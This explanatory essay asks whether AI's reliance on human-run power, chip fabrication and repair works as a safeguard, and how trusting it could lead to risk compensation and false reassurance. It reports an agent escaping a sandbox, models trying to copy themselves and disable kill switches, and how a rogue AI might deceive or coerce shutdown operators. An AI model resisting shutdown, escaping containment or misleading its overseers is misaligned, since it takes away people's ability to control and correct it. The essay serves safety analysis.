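# Risk compensation and false reassurance from physical safeguards on AI

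## Human-run infrastructure as a last line of defence

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres that need electricity and working chips, and for now human workers keep all of this going. Some writers on AI safety regard this dependence on people as a last line of defence, expected to hold after all other safeguards have failed. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, people could in principle cut its power or stop making chips for it, and a system that harmed the workers it relied on would damage itself. However, developers and regulators who trust this barrier might accept riskier AI than they otherwise would, which would offset some or all of the safety it provides.

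### Misalignment, alignment and containment

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the model's outputs score well, and nobody fully understands what the finished settings do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, describe such models as grown rather than crafted. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects their conclusion but agrees that engineers cannot design today's kind of model to predictably follow instructions or prioritise human values.

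Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what was intended. Containment, also called boxing, means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever its goals are. For example, developers test new models in sealed software environments with no internet access. *Where is our AI kill switch?* (Väre, 2026) likens these environments to the airtight boxes in which laboratories study poisons and viruses. Containment can fail. In July 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a repository where developers share AI models.

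Like containment, dependence on human labour would constrain an AI system whatever its goals were. But this dependence is a by-product of how the industry works rather than a deliberate safeguard, and companies could remove it for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Physical chokepoints

A physical chokepoint is a part of AI's supply chain, such as power, chips or repair, that stops without human labour.

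Electricity is the most familiar example. People operate the power plants and maintain the lines, substations and transformers that connect the plants to data centres. A data centre with no backup power stops as soon as it loses its supply.

Chip fabrication works on a much longer timescale. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, estimates that a GPU, the kind of processor on which most large models run, lasts about five to seven years. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. A few firms dominate each step, and engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship. Lee made this point in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He thought that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines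 and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Computers also need people to repair their hardware, because servers fail, cooling equipment wears out and storms bring down cables. Few if any robots have the dexterity to replace a failing server or mend an overhead power line, as Lee has noted in his newsletter, Understanding AI. One of his readers concluded from this that governments should consider banning robots that could do such work, so that computers still need people to maintain them.

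These examples differ in how quickly a stoppage would affect an AI system. Losing power could halt it in seconds, while a closed chip factory would leave every existing data centre running and would matter only as the installed chips wore out or the system tried to grow. The examples also differ in whether anyone has to act. Cutting the power requires someone to decide to do it and be able to carry it out, whereas an AI system that killed the workers it depends on would run down without any such decision.

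All of this protection ends once AI is self-sufficient, meaning it has enough machinery to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Cotra proposed this milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The machinery she describes includes chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots that could build and maintain that industry. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach the milestone within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

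### The case for relying on chokepoints

The simplest argument is that an AI system that depends on people has a reason not to kill them. AI Impacts makes this argument against a scenario common in writing on AI risk, in which a superintelligent system kills everyone at once. A system with long-term goals must keep running to pursue them, which requires power and parts that human workers supply. If it killed everyone before it could replace those workers, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested.

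AI Impacts answers several of the obvious objections. A very capable system might work out how to do all the jobs itself, but it could not be confident of success without testing, and people would notice tests of chip-making or grid maintenance far more easily than a lie about its goals. It might instead persuade or coerce the people who have the skills, but it would then need the cooperation of specialists scattered across the world, which looks harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. Or it might not care about its survival. AI Impacts replies that a system without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power, though it concedes that murder-suicide happens among humans and deserves some thought for AI too.

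In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer summarised his team's work on how an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. The team judged that an AI would have to do all four of the following to succeed: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without human support. The three researchers based this conclusion on scenarios they built, and did not test it by experiment. Vermeer also thought it plausible that someone could build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

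The argument is much stronger against early extinction than against loss of control. Cotra argues that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks for them. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled, yet those people have often had very little say.

Another argument is that physical infrastructure is slow to build and hard to hide. Anyone with access to a model's files can quickly copy them across a border, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and usually several permits. An AI system that wanted to escape its dependence on people would have to assemble much more than one such site. On this view, the need for physical preparation gives people more time, because a misaligned system has to plan for longer and act where inspectors, neighbours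 and utilities can see what is going on. A botched attempt might also serve as a warning shot, a limited, visible failure that prompts people to act before a larger one.

How well this safeguard works depends on whether an AI's preparations to do without human-run infrastructure would look suspicious. AI Impacts imagines a system that starts running chip factories or its own power grid without being asked. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate these activities themselves, because automated production would be faster and cheaper. If she is right, the last steps towards self-sufficient AI would be visible but would look like ordinary investment.

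The remaining argument for chokepoints is that they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as software safeguards. Defence in depth means using several safeguards, ideally independent, so that no single failure is enough to cause disaster. Suppose that a software monitor and a power cut-off would each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. If a single cause can defeat both, they may fail together as often as one time in ten, in which case the second safeguard adds nothing. Defenders of chokepoints argue that a flaw in a monitoring program does not jam a circuit breaker, and that a system that can tamper with every digital control in a building may still be unable to stop a technician with a key.

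However, both safeguards depend on people. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false readings so that they saw no need for one. An adversarial system would try to cause several failures at once. The one-in-a-hundred figure is therefore the best case, and nobody has measured how much worse the real figure is.

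### Levers in the energy sector

Proposals from 2026 apply this reasoning to electricity, combining disclosure rules with emergency shutdown powers. Before a very large data centre received a grid connection, its operator would have to disclose who owned the site, who its main customers were, whether it would train or run the most advanced models, and whether anyone could shut it down in an emergency. Independent auditors would check the answers. An operator that refused to disclose this information might wait longer for power, receive less of it, or lose the status that shields some customers from emergency cuts. After the site opened, the operator would report major changes, such as new chips, new customers or more backup generators. In a declared emergency, authorities could legally cut the supply. The site would also have manual shutdown controls, separate from the software that ran everything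 else.

Most of these measures have counterparts in existing practice, though nobody designed those with AI in mind. During the February 2021 power emergency, the Texas grid operator cut up to about 10,500 megawatts of customer load to save the grid. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electric utility, has terms for blockchain computing customers that let it limit them to 5% of their recent peak demand on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. These cases show that utilities can interrupt large customers, including computing customers. They are weaker evidence that utilities could interrupt a customer whose computers are working to prevent it.

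The proposals present energy controls as one uncertain layer to add to model testing, chip controls and oversight of cloud providers, and explicitly reject the idea that the grid is a kill switch for AI. Operators could get round the controls with backup generators, private gas turbines or sites abroad. An indiscriminate power cut might also take down hospital or banking systems housed in the same building. The controls are most effective while dangerous AI needs large, visible sites, and become less effective if it gets cheap and easy to spread the AI across many small ones.

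Colgan and colleagues are more sceptical still. They place disconnection from the grid last of six steps, after monitoring, revoking the system's credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility and forcing network providers to cut it off. They call this last step a weak backstop at best for the United States today. They also find that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. One such proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down. The bill was still in committee in Congress in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

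### Risk compensation and false reassurance

An extra layer of protection, even a weak one, seems worth having if everything else stays the same. The worry about chokepoints is that other things would change, through two separate effects. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has made, or seems to have made, the activity safer. False reassurance means believing a safeguard is stronger than it is.

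Risk compensation and false reassurance can occur separately, as the example of a beach with a lifeguard shows. One couple know exactly how far out the lifeguard can reach a swimmer and how often she would be too late. Because she is there, they let their daughter swim further from the shore than they would on a beach without a lifeguard. This is risk compensation without false reassurance, since they are taking more risk but have judged the lifeguard correctly. Another couple believe that the lifeguard stays until six, when she leaves at five, but they keep their son in the shallows all afternoon, just as they would on any beach. They have false reassurance without risk compensation, and their mistake does no harm until they act on it.

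The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that riskier behaviour cancels. In the beach example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the lifeguard would cut the daughter's risk of drowning from 10 in a million to 4 in a million if she swam where she always had, an expected benefit of 6 in a million. If she now swims further out and her risk is 7, her parents' decision has cancelled 3 of the 6, an offset of 50%. An offset above 100% means the safeguard does net harm. If her risk rose to 12, for example, the offset would be 133% and she would have been safer without a lifeguard.

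A developer might estimate correctly that a power cut would stop a runaway AI system nine times in ten, and therefore release a model it would otherwise have held back. A regulator might believe that a cut-off would take minutes when it would really take days, but still demand the same tests as before. In the worst case, the two combine, and decision-makers take on an amount of risk suited to a barrier they do not have. Better information about the barrier can correct false reassurance, but it cannot be relied on to prevent risk compensation, since the first couple on the beach were already fully informed.

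The way public figures talk makes it easy to imagine false reassurance about stopping AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that people will "always have something to stop them", but also explains that powerful systems run across many computers and have no single plug to pull. The remark is evidence that he believes AI can be stopped, but it doesn't show whether that belief has made any particular decision about AI less cautious.

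Few sources directly address whether AI developers take more risk when they believe that AI's dependence on human-run infrastructure protects them, and nobody appears to have measured it. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a forum post in favour of building automatic shutdown devices, mentions the objection that careless use of such measures could inspire a false sense of security and that solving alignment would be better, but it offers no data. An answer therefore has to draw on models of how a safeguard alters a decision, research on other hazards (economists have argued about whether riskier behaviour offsets safety gains since Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules), and what AI developers have recently done when they trusted a barrier.

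## How strong the barrier is, and why it is easily overrated

AI's dependence on people is a stronger barrier to early extinction than to loss of control. It helps against a system that causes a blackout or a war only if somebody shuts the system down in time. People who hear that AI cannot survive without humans may assume that the barrier prevents all of these outcomes.

### How long AI will need people

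Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026 because she thought "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague to be worth arguing about. Her test is whether the AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. For a while they could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

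Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI system that could run a power station would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the station. Cotra doubts that this gap would last long, because she expects the AI industry to automate widely within a couple of years of having the technology. She gives a ten-year forecast but thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years.

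Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening. In a debate with Cotra, he said that reporting on robots had taught him to expect delays. Six years earlier, he had visited a university campus where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and had written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back. He estimates that once someone has a humanoid robot with all the physical abilities of a person, it would take another ten to twenty years to produce the hundred million or more needed for a replacement workforce.

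Cotra and Lee first disagree about robot hands. Lee points out that a human hand is full of touch sensors and can move very precisely, and that dancing may be easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, in which case better AI would quickly make existing machines more useful, though she would like to know more about the physical limits of robot hands.

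Lee's other worry about robots is repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades. He therefore expects companies to keep buying simpler, specialised machines and hiring people to carry parts to them and fix them.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how behind Lee's doubts about restarting the chip factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on these skills because automating them is profitable. She adds that more capable systems could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error, though they would do the job badly at first. Lee is less sure that automation would be profitable. A chip factory without staff would save on wages, but he asks whether it would produce chips much faster. Cotra sees the incentive in building more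 factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer, can easily supply.

Neither forecast rests on a measured trend. Cotra and Lee largely agree that their minds would be changed by data on the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. Until such figures exist, a regulator relying on human labour as a barrier has to plan for both forecasts, because a rule that would be safe for decades under Lee's could be obsolete in ten years under Cotra's. The end of the barrier might not be obvious either. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd tasks throughout the industry and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them. Someone who learned in 2026 that AI needs people could easily still believe it after it had stopped being true.

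### Fewer workers, under AI direction

AI could become much harder to stop while it still needed some people. Cotra described a weaker milestone, in which a thousand people keep a population of AI systems running by doing unskilled physical work. They wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. In their discussion, Lee agreed that something like this would be possible in theory at least a decade before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

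Lee and Cotra disagreed about how many people AI would need. Lee thought it would take far more than a few thousand, and perhaps tens of millions, because the work is scattered across the world. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile to do the one job in a hundred that the machines there cannot do, and someone else has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to connect a cable. Cotra found it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly all of the work, with thousands of people filling the gaps. She guesses that AI today needs tens of millions of people.

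The number of people an AI system needs matters because the barrier consists of their ability to refuse to work. A system that needs tens of millions of people needs the cooperation of whole industries in many countries. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, Cotra points out, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. Skill matters too, because a chip engineer who quits may take years to replace, while almost anyone can follow instructions through an earpiece. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it needs over time, since nobody can tell how much of the barrier is left without that count.

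### Harm that does not require self-sufficiency

The RAND study of human extinction shows how easily a true claim about the barrier can turn into a much broader one. The three researchers tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that extinction would be very hard, but not impossible, to cause. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they counted only the death of every person as extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would not count, because more than 800,000 people would survive. Nuclear war did not count either, although Vermeer expected it to be cataclysmic.

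Because the definition is this narrow, the team's list of requirements includes the ability to carry on without human support. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to keep working after society began to collapse, so that it could find and kill the survivors. A system that stopped when the power stations did would not cause extinction, but it could already have killed billions of people. It might not have intended to outlive them, or it might have misjudged how its actions would affect its own power supply.

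Great harm is still difficult to cause. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines people who use AI to attack the grid, rather than an AI system acting for itself. It estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage, which is about ten thousand times the disruption of any cyberattack on a power grid so far. But an attacker would face this difficulty whether or not AI could survive without people, so it is not evidence that AI's reliance on human-run infrastructure prevents such harm.

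Lee also thinks people have physical advantages well beyond their role as repair workers. In Understanding AI, he argues that a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, would have to learn about the world through slow experiments, and would face opponents who could ask other AI models of similar ability for help. If he is right, someone who looked only at chokepoints might underrate human control. But his argument depends on people keeping control of those resources, and companies have commercial reasons to hand more and more of the work to AI.

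### The commercial pressure to automate

Human labour does not have to slow this handover down. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any job they can do remotely from a computer. Such systems could then use workers in construction and manufacturing to build robots that could end AI's dependence on human labour. Within a year or a few years, she thinks, those robots might be able to run and repair the chip factories and gather the raw materials. She expects this whether or not people still control the AI, since people would want to automate physical work for their own reasons.

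In his debate with Cotra, Lee predicted that machines would take over 95 to 99% of a job, that companies would hire people for the remainder, and that production would then expand. Employment figures could then make the barrier look stronger than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people make all the chips for AI and that companies automate 99% of their work. A hundred people could now make as many chips as before. If demand for chips grows a hundredfold, the industry will still employ 10,000 people and may look as dependent on them as ever. But an AI system that stayed at its original size would need only a hundred of them.

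The barrier can weaken without any company deciding to remove it. A chipmaker might automate a night shift it cannot staff, and a utility might buy a robot that inspects power lines more cheaply. Neither has to consider how many people AI needs in total.

### The rising cost of cutting AI off

People may come to rely more on AI as its need for them declines. Switching off a model that is still being tested might set its developer back a few days. If thousands of companies use the model to answer customers, write software and manage their stock, switching it off would interrupt all of them at once. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt these workflows overnight. The article also reports that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. Barlet has a commercial interest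 in the subject because Illumio sells security products, but large computer failures have caused similar disruption.

A shutdown can remain technically possible while becoming much harder to justify. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. Growing dependence on AI could move a society towards the "extremely costly" kind even if every circuit breaker still worked.

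Reliance on an AI system can delay its shutdown by making the shutdown more expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rogue AI would cause $1,000 billion of damage if left running, and that shutting it down would prevent all of it. If the shutdown costs $10 billion, officials who weigh only the expected costs should act as soon as they think there is more than a 1% chance that the AI has gone rogue. If society's reliance on the system has raised the cost to $300 billion, they should wait until the chance is above 30%. Stronger evidence usually takes longer to gather, and the AI keeps running in the meantime.

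This dependence also gives governments good reason to secure AI's power supply. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that grid failures and attacks on AI data centres could spread disruption to other critical infrastructure. It calls for faster power permits and, by 2030, at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing capacity and $2 billion in physical and cyber defences. Protecting sites against saboteurs and storms is sensible, but it could also make them harder for the authorities to stop, unless the government keeps a separate, well-guarded way to switch them off.

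Preparing to operate without the AI for a while would have the opposite effect. A hospital that can go back to manual scheduling, or a bank that has a second system ready, loses less in a shutdown, so a shutdown is easier to order. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy as AI becomes part of economic and social systems. However, companies usually adopt AI to save money, and such preparations cost money every year.

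### Power and computers out of reach

A government can cut off only the electricity and computers it controls. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out that AI systems run across many data centres around the world, and backup generators or private power stations can power a site without the grid. Officials may not know which data centres run the most advanced models.

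Foreign sites present a legal obstacle as well as a practical one. In NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, Helen Toner says emergency shutdowns could help "to some extent, but not completely", partly because AI can run on computers outside American jurisdiction. A power cut in Virginia does not stop a copy of the model running in another country. This is one reason to guard a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help improve this protection.

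If a rogue system had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice:

- Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space might damage the AI's hardware, but nobody knows how much. They would also damage the power and communications that people needed to fight back, and other countries might mistake them for a nuclear attack.
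- A shutdown of the global internet would disrupt essential services, and the network has so many alternative routes that the shutdown would probably be incomplete.
- Other AI tools, released to compete with the rogue system or delete it, might do less damage, but they are still speculative and could themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable, which made prevention more important, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. His findings have little bearing on whether a power cut would stop an AI confined to a few known buildings, because he left such local measures out of the study and assumed an AI that could already function without human maintainers. He did suggest that where authorities could identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region might be better than an electromagnetic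 pulse. Cutting power is therefore most useful before the AI has spread, when the evidence that anything is wrong may also be weakest.

### The people who would have to act

Even if cutting the power would stop the system, operators must notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the system, be able to stop it and be willing to do so. Suppose each of these four conditions is met 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four are met is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An engineer who finds in tests that the circuit breaker works nine times in ten might tell a regulator that the safeguard is 90% reliable, when the whole procedure would fail about one time in three. For the procedure to be 90% reliable, each condition would have to be met about 97.4% of the time.

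These figures are invented, and real failures might not be independent. The procedure would work 90% of the time if all four links always failed together, but only 60% of the time if no two ever did. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown could also lower the figures. If it cut the operators' chance of noticing from 90% to 45% and changed nothing else, the procedure would work about 33% of the time.

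Noticing may be the hardest part to keep up over many years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave people to watch for failures. People do this job badly. They lose practice at running the system by hand, yet have to take over when it is behaving most strangely. They also struggle to pay attention to a screen on which almost nothing happens. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

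Later research found that people also do worse when the thing they are looking for is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When the answer is almost always "nothing there", people learn to give it quickly. Some of these errors may be hasty responses. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that volunteers rarely missed rare targets if they could correct their last answer. An operator at a data centre might not have that chance if the AI could do its damage in minutes.

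These were laboratory tasks, and nobody appears to have run similar experiments on people watching for a rogue AI. The results are still worrying, because a rogue AI would appear far less often than one time in a hundred. Drivers who supervise partly automated cars have a similar job, and laws that require human oversight of AI depend on people being able to do it. Automatic alarms would help with lapses of attention, but staff might well learn to assume that the alarm was wrong before a real emergency came. If an alarm went off by mistake on one day in a hundred, and a real emergency happened on one day in ten thousand, staff would answer roughly a hundred false alarms for one real one over about 27 years. Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

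Officials who receive a genuine warning may still not know what they are dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency" describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. Another *Infinite Potential* report, on "societal warfare", covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which a Chinese influence campaign escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response quickly enough to be useful. Exercises like these can show where a decision might stall, but not how often it would in a real emergency.

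Someone must also have the authority to shut the AI down. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the company's own head of technology gets to press the button when the AI is part of software the company bought. If both notice a problem but each waits for the other to act, the AI keeps running.

Once operators decide to shut an AI down, they need a control that still works. In the robot insurgency scenario, RAND imagined that AI had taken over the control systems for water and power, so an instruction sent through those systems might have achieved nothing. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. Operators should therefore not rely on the AI, or on any system it can alter, to confirm that a shutdown has worked.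 Neither example proves that a model could defeat a manual breaker it could not reach.

Finally, the person at the switch has to be willing to use it. A technician who stops a large data centre by mistake causes an expensive and visible failure, while one who waits another ten minutes for better evidence usually turns out to have been right. Managers can reduce this reluctance by promising not to punish honest mistakes and by holding regular drills, which would also expose broken controls and unclear lines of authority. But trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, as Bainbridge pointed out, and a misaligned AI might well produce one.

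## How a safeguard changes the decision to deploy

A physical safeguard can affect safety before anyone has to use it, because it can change what developers decide to release. Economists and political scientists have modeled such decisions. These models can show that a trusted safeguard would increase risk under certain assumptions, but not that real developers meet those assumptions. The figures in them are illustrations rather than estimates.

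### A simple rule for deployment

Consider a developer deciding whether to release a finished AI system. Let B be the benefit it expects from the release, p the chance that the system fails dangerously, q the chance that the barrier then holds, and L the loss if it does not. Harm requires both the system and the barrier to fail, so the expected loss is p(1 − q)L. A developer that cares only about expected gains and losses will release the system if

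B > p(1 − q)L.

This rule is only an illustration, since real companies also think about their reputation, the law and what their rivals are doing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100 if no barrier stops it, and that releasing it brings a benefit of 2. With no barrier, the expected loss is 10 and the developer keeps the system back. If the developer believes a barrier would work nine times in ten, it calculates an expected loss of 1 and releases the system. But if the barrier works only half the time, the expected loss is 5, more than twice the benefit, and a developer that knew this would not have released the system.

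The developer breaks even when q is 0.8, so a mistake about the barrier changes its decision only if the estimated and true values of q are on opposite sides of 0.8. If the developer thinks q is 0.95 when it is really 0.85, it releases the system either way. If it thinks q is 0.85 when it is really 0.75, it releases a system it would have held back had it known the true value.

Trust in the barrier also leads the developer to accept a more dangerous system. With no barrier, the developer would release a system worth 2 only if the chance of failure were below 2%. If it believes q is 0.9, it will accept any chance of failure below 20%. If the barrier actually works only half the time, a system near that limit has an expected loss of about 10, the same as the original system with no barrier.

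Better information prevents these mistakes only if the developer bears the whole loss. A catastrophe would mostly hurt other people, so suppose the developer bears a tenth of L. A developer that knows q is 0.5 then expects to lose only 0.5 itself, so it releases the system for a benefit of 2, even though the total expected loss is 5.

However, the developer would have released the system even without the barrier, because its share of the expected loss would have been 1, which is still less than 2. The barrier cuts the total expected loss from 10 to 5, and no riskier behaviour offsets this reduction.

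The result is different if the developer bears 30% of the loss. With no barrier, its share of the expected loss is 3 and it does not deploy. With a barrier that works half the time, its share is 1.5 and it deploys, raising the total expected loss from zero to 5. The developer judges the barrier correctly, but deploys because it finds its own share of the remaining risk acceptable.

### The dangerous valley

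*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "dangerous valley". The paper describes three levels of safety. Even a selfish developer withholds a very unsafe system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. The developer releases a very safe system, and little is likely to go wrong. In the valley between these levels, the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for the release to benefit society. In the example of the developer that bears 30% of the loss, the valley runs from a q of one third, where the developer becomes willing to release the system, to a q of 0.8, where the benefit begins to exceed the total loss (assuming that only the developer benefits).

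Guest and colleagues wrote about alignment, which makes a system more useful as well as safer. A circuit breaker does not make an AI system better at its job, so it could encourage a developer to deploy only by making the risk look smaller. But the valley depends on how the developer compares its own gains and losses, and a physical barrier would change that comparison in the same way.

As Guest and colleagues point out, regulators can enter the valley too, and so can anyone else who influences the decision, including the public. The valley can also appear before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system that might be dangerous even in the laboratory. A developer may enter it without realising, because nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe precisely.

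Guest and colleagues treat false reassurance as a separate problem. For example, decision-makers may see that today's systems cause little harm and conclude that AI in general is under control, even though safety techniques that work on current systems may fail on more capable ones. Guest and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which misbehaved conspicuously after its release. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make it behave better. They suggest that the world may have been better off because it did not, since the episode drew attention to alignment without doing much harm.

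### When the developer chooses how far to go

Besides deciding whether to deploy an AI system, a developer chooses how capable to make it and how widely to deploy it. The economist Philip Trammell modelled this choice for a single developer. In his model, people outside the company first do a certain amount of safety work, and the developer then makes its choice in response.

Trammell uses four quantities:

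- C stands for how capable the AI is and how widely the developer deploys it. At C = 0, the developer goes as far as it can without any risk of catastrophe.
- S stands for the amount of safety work. A barrier that made a catastrophe less likely would increase S.
- P is the chance of survival, meaning that the AI does not cause an existential catastrophe.
- k is how much better the developer considers life without the AI than a catastrophe.

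He assumes that the chance of survival is P = e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is the amount of safety work. More capability lowers P, and more safety work raises it. Only the ratio of C to S matters, so if S doubles and the developer then doubles C, P stays the same.

The developer's payoff is zero in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. Trammell measures C in units that each add one unit of benefit to the developer. The developer's expected payoff is therefore P(C + k), or e^(−C/S)(C + k).

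Increasing C slightly adds to the reward for surviving, which raises this payoff at a rate of e^(−C/S). It also makes survival less likely, which lowers the payoff at a rate of e^(−C/S)(C + k)/S. The two rates are equal when (C + k)/S = 1, so the developer's best choice is C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the risk from even a little capability outweighs the reward, and the developer chooses C = 0.

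The table shows the results when k = 1. In the fourth row, the developer cannot raise C above 3. In the last row, the developer believes S is 4, but it is actually 2.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8, with a limit of 3 on C | 3 | 0.69 |
| 2, but the developer believes 4 | 3 | 0.22 |

When S doubles from 2 to 4, the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%. If the developer had left C at 1, the chance would have risen to 78%. The safety work alone would have reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, but the developer's change to C added about 31, offsetting roughly 178% of the reduction.

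This happens because safety work reduces how much each extra unit of capability, C, lowers the developer's chance of survival. The developer therefore chooses more C. In this example, it triples C when S only doubles, so the ratio of C to S rises. Trammell compares safety work to a technology for growing carrots more cheaply. When carrots are cheaper, shoppers may end up buying fewer potatoes, where carrots stand for capability and potatoes for the chance of survival.

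The result can hold even when the developer is careful and well informed. The developer's expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to 1.9 when S doubles, because it values the extra capability more than the lost safety. But someone who cared mainly about humanity's survival, perhaps for the sake of future generations, would prefer that the safety work had never happened.

The size of the effect depends heavily on k. If the developer thinks life without AI is no better than a catastrophe, k is zero and P stays at about 37% however much safety work other people do, so the offset is exactly 100%. If the developer thinks life without AI would be worse than a catastrophe, k is negative and safety work improves the chance of survival. Trammell considers a positive k more typical.

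### Limits on capability and mistakes about safety

Trammell's simplest model assumes that the developer can always gain more by raising C. But real technologies have limits, because extra capability costs money and at some point would not be worth having even if it were perfectly safe. Once the developer reaches such a limit, it cannot respond to further safety work by raising C, so the work makes everyone safer.

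The fourth row of the table shows this recovery. With C limited to 3, a developer facing S = 4 is already at the limit, so doubling S again, to 8, raises the chance of survival from 47% to 69% with no offsetting increase in C. But recovery can take a lot of safety work, since S would have to reach about 300 to bring the chance of survival back to 99%.

Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led many more people to fly. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Racing drivers seem to compensate for safety improvements more than ordinary drivers do, and he suspects this is partly because they are further from such a limit.

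A false belief about safety can make the outcome much worse. In the last row of the table, the developer believes S is 4 and chooses C = 3, which would be the best choice if that were true. The chance of survival would then be 47%, but because S is only 2, it is 22%. If the developer had known the true value of S, it would have chosen C = 1, and the chance of survival would have been 61%.

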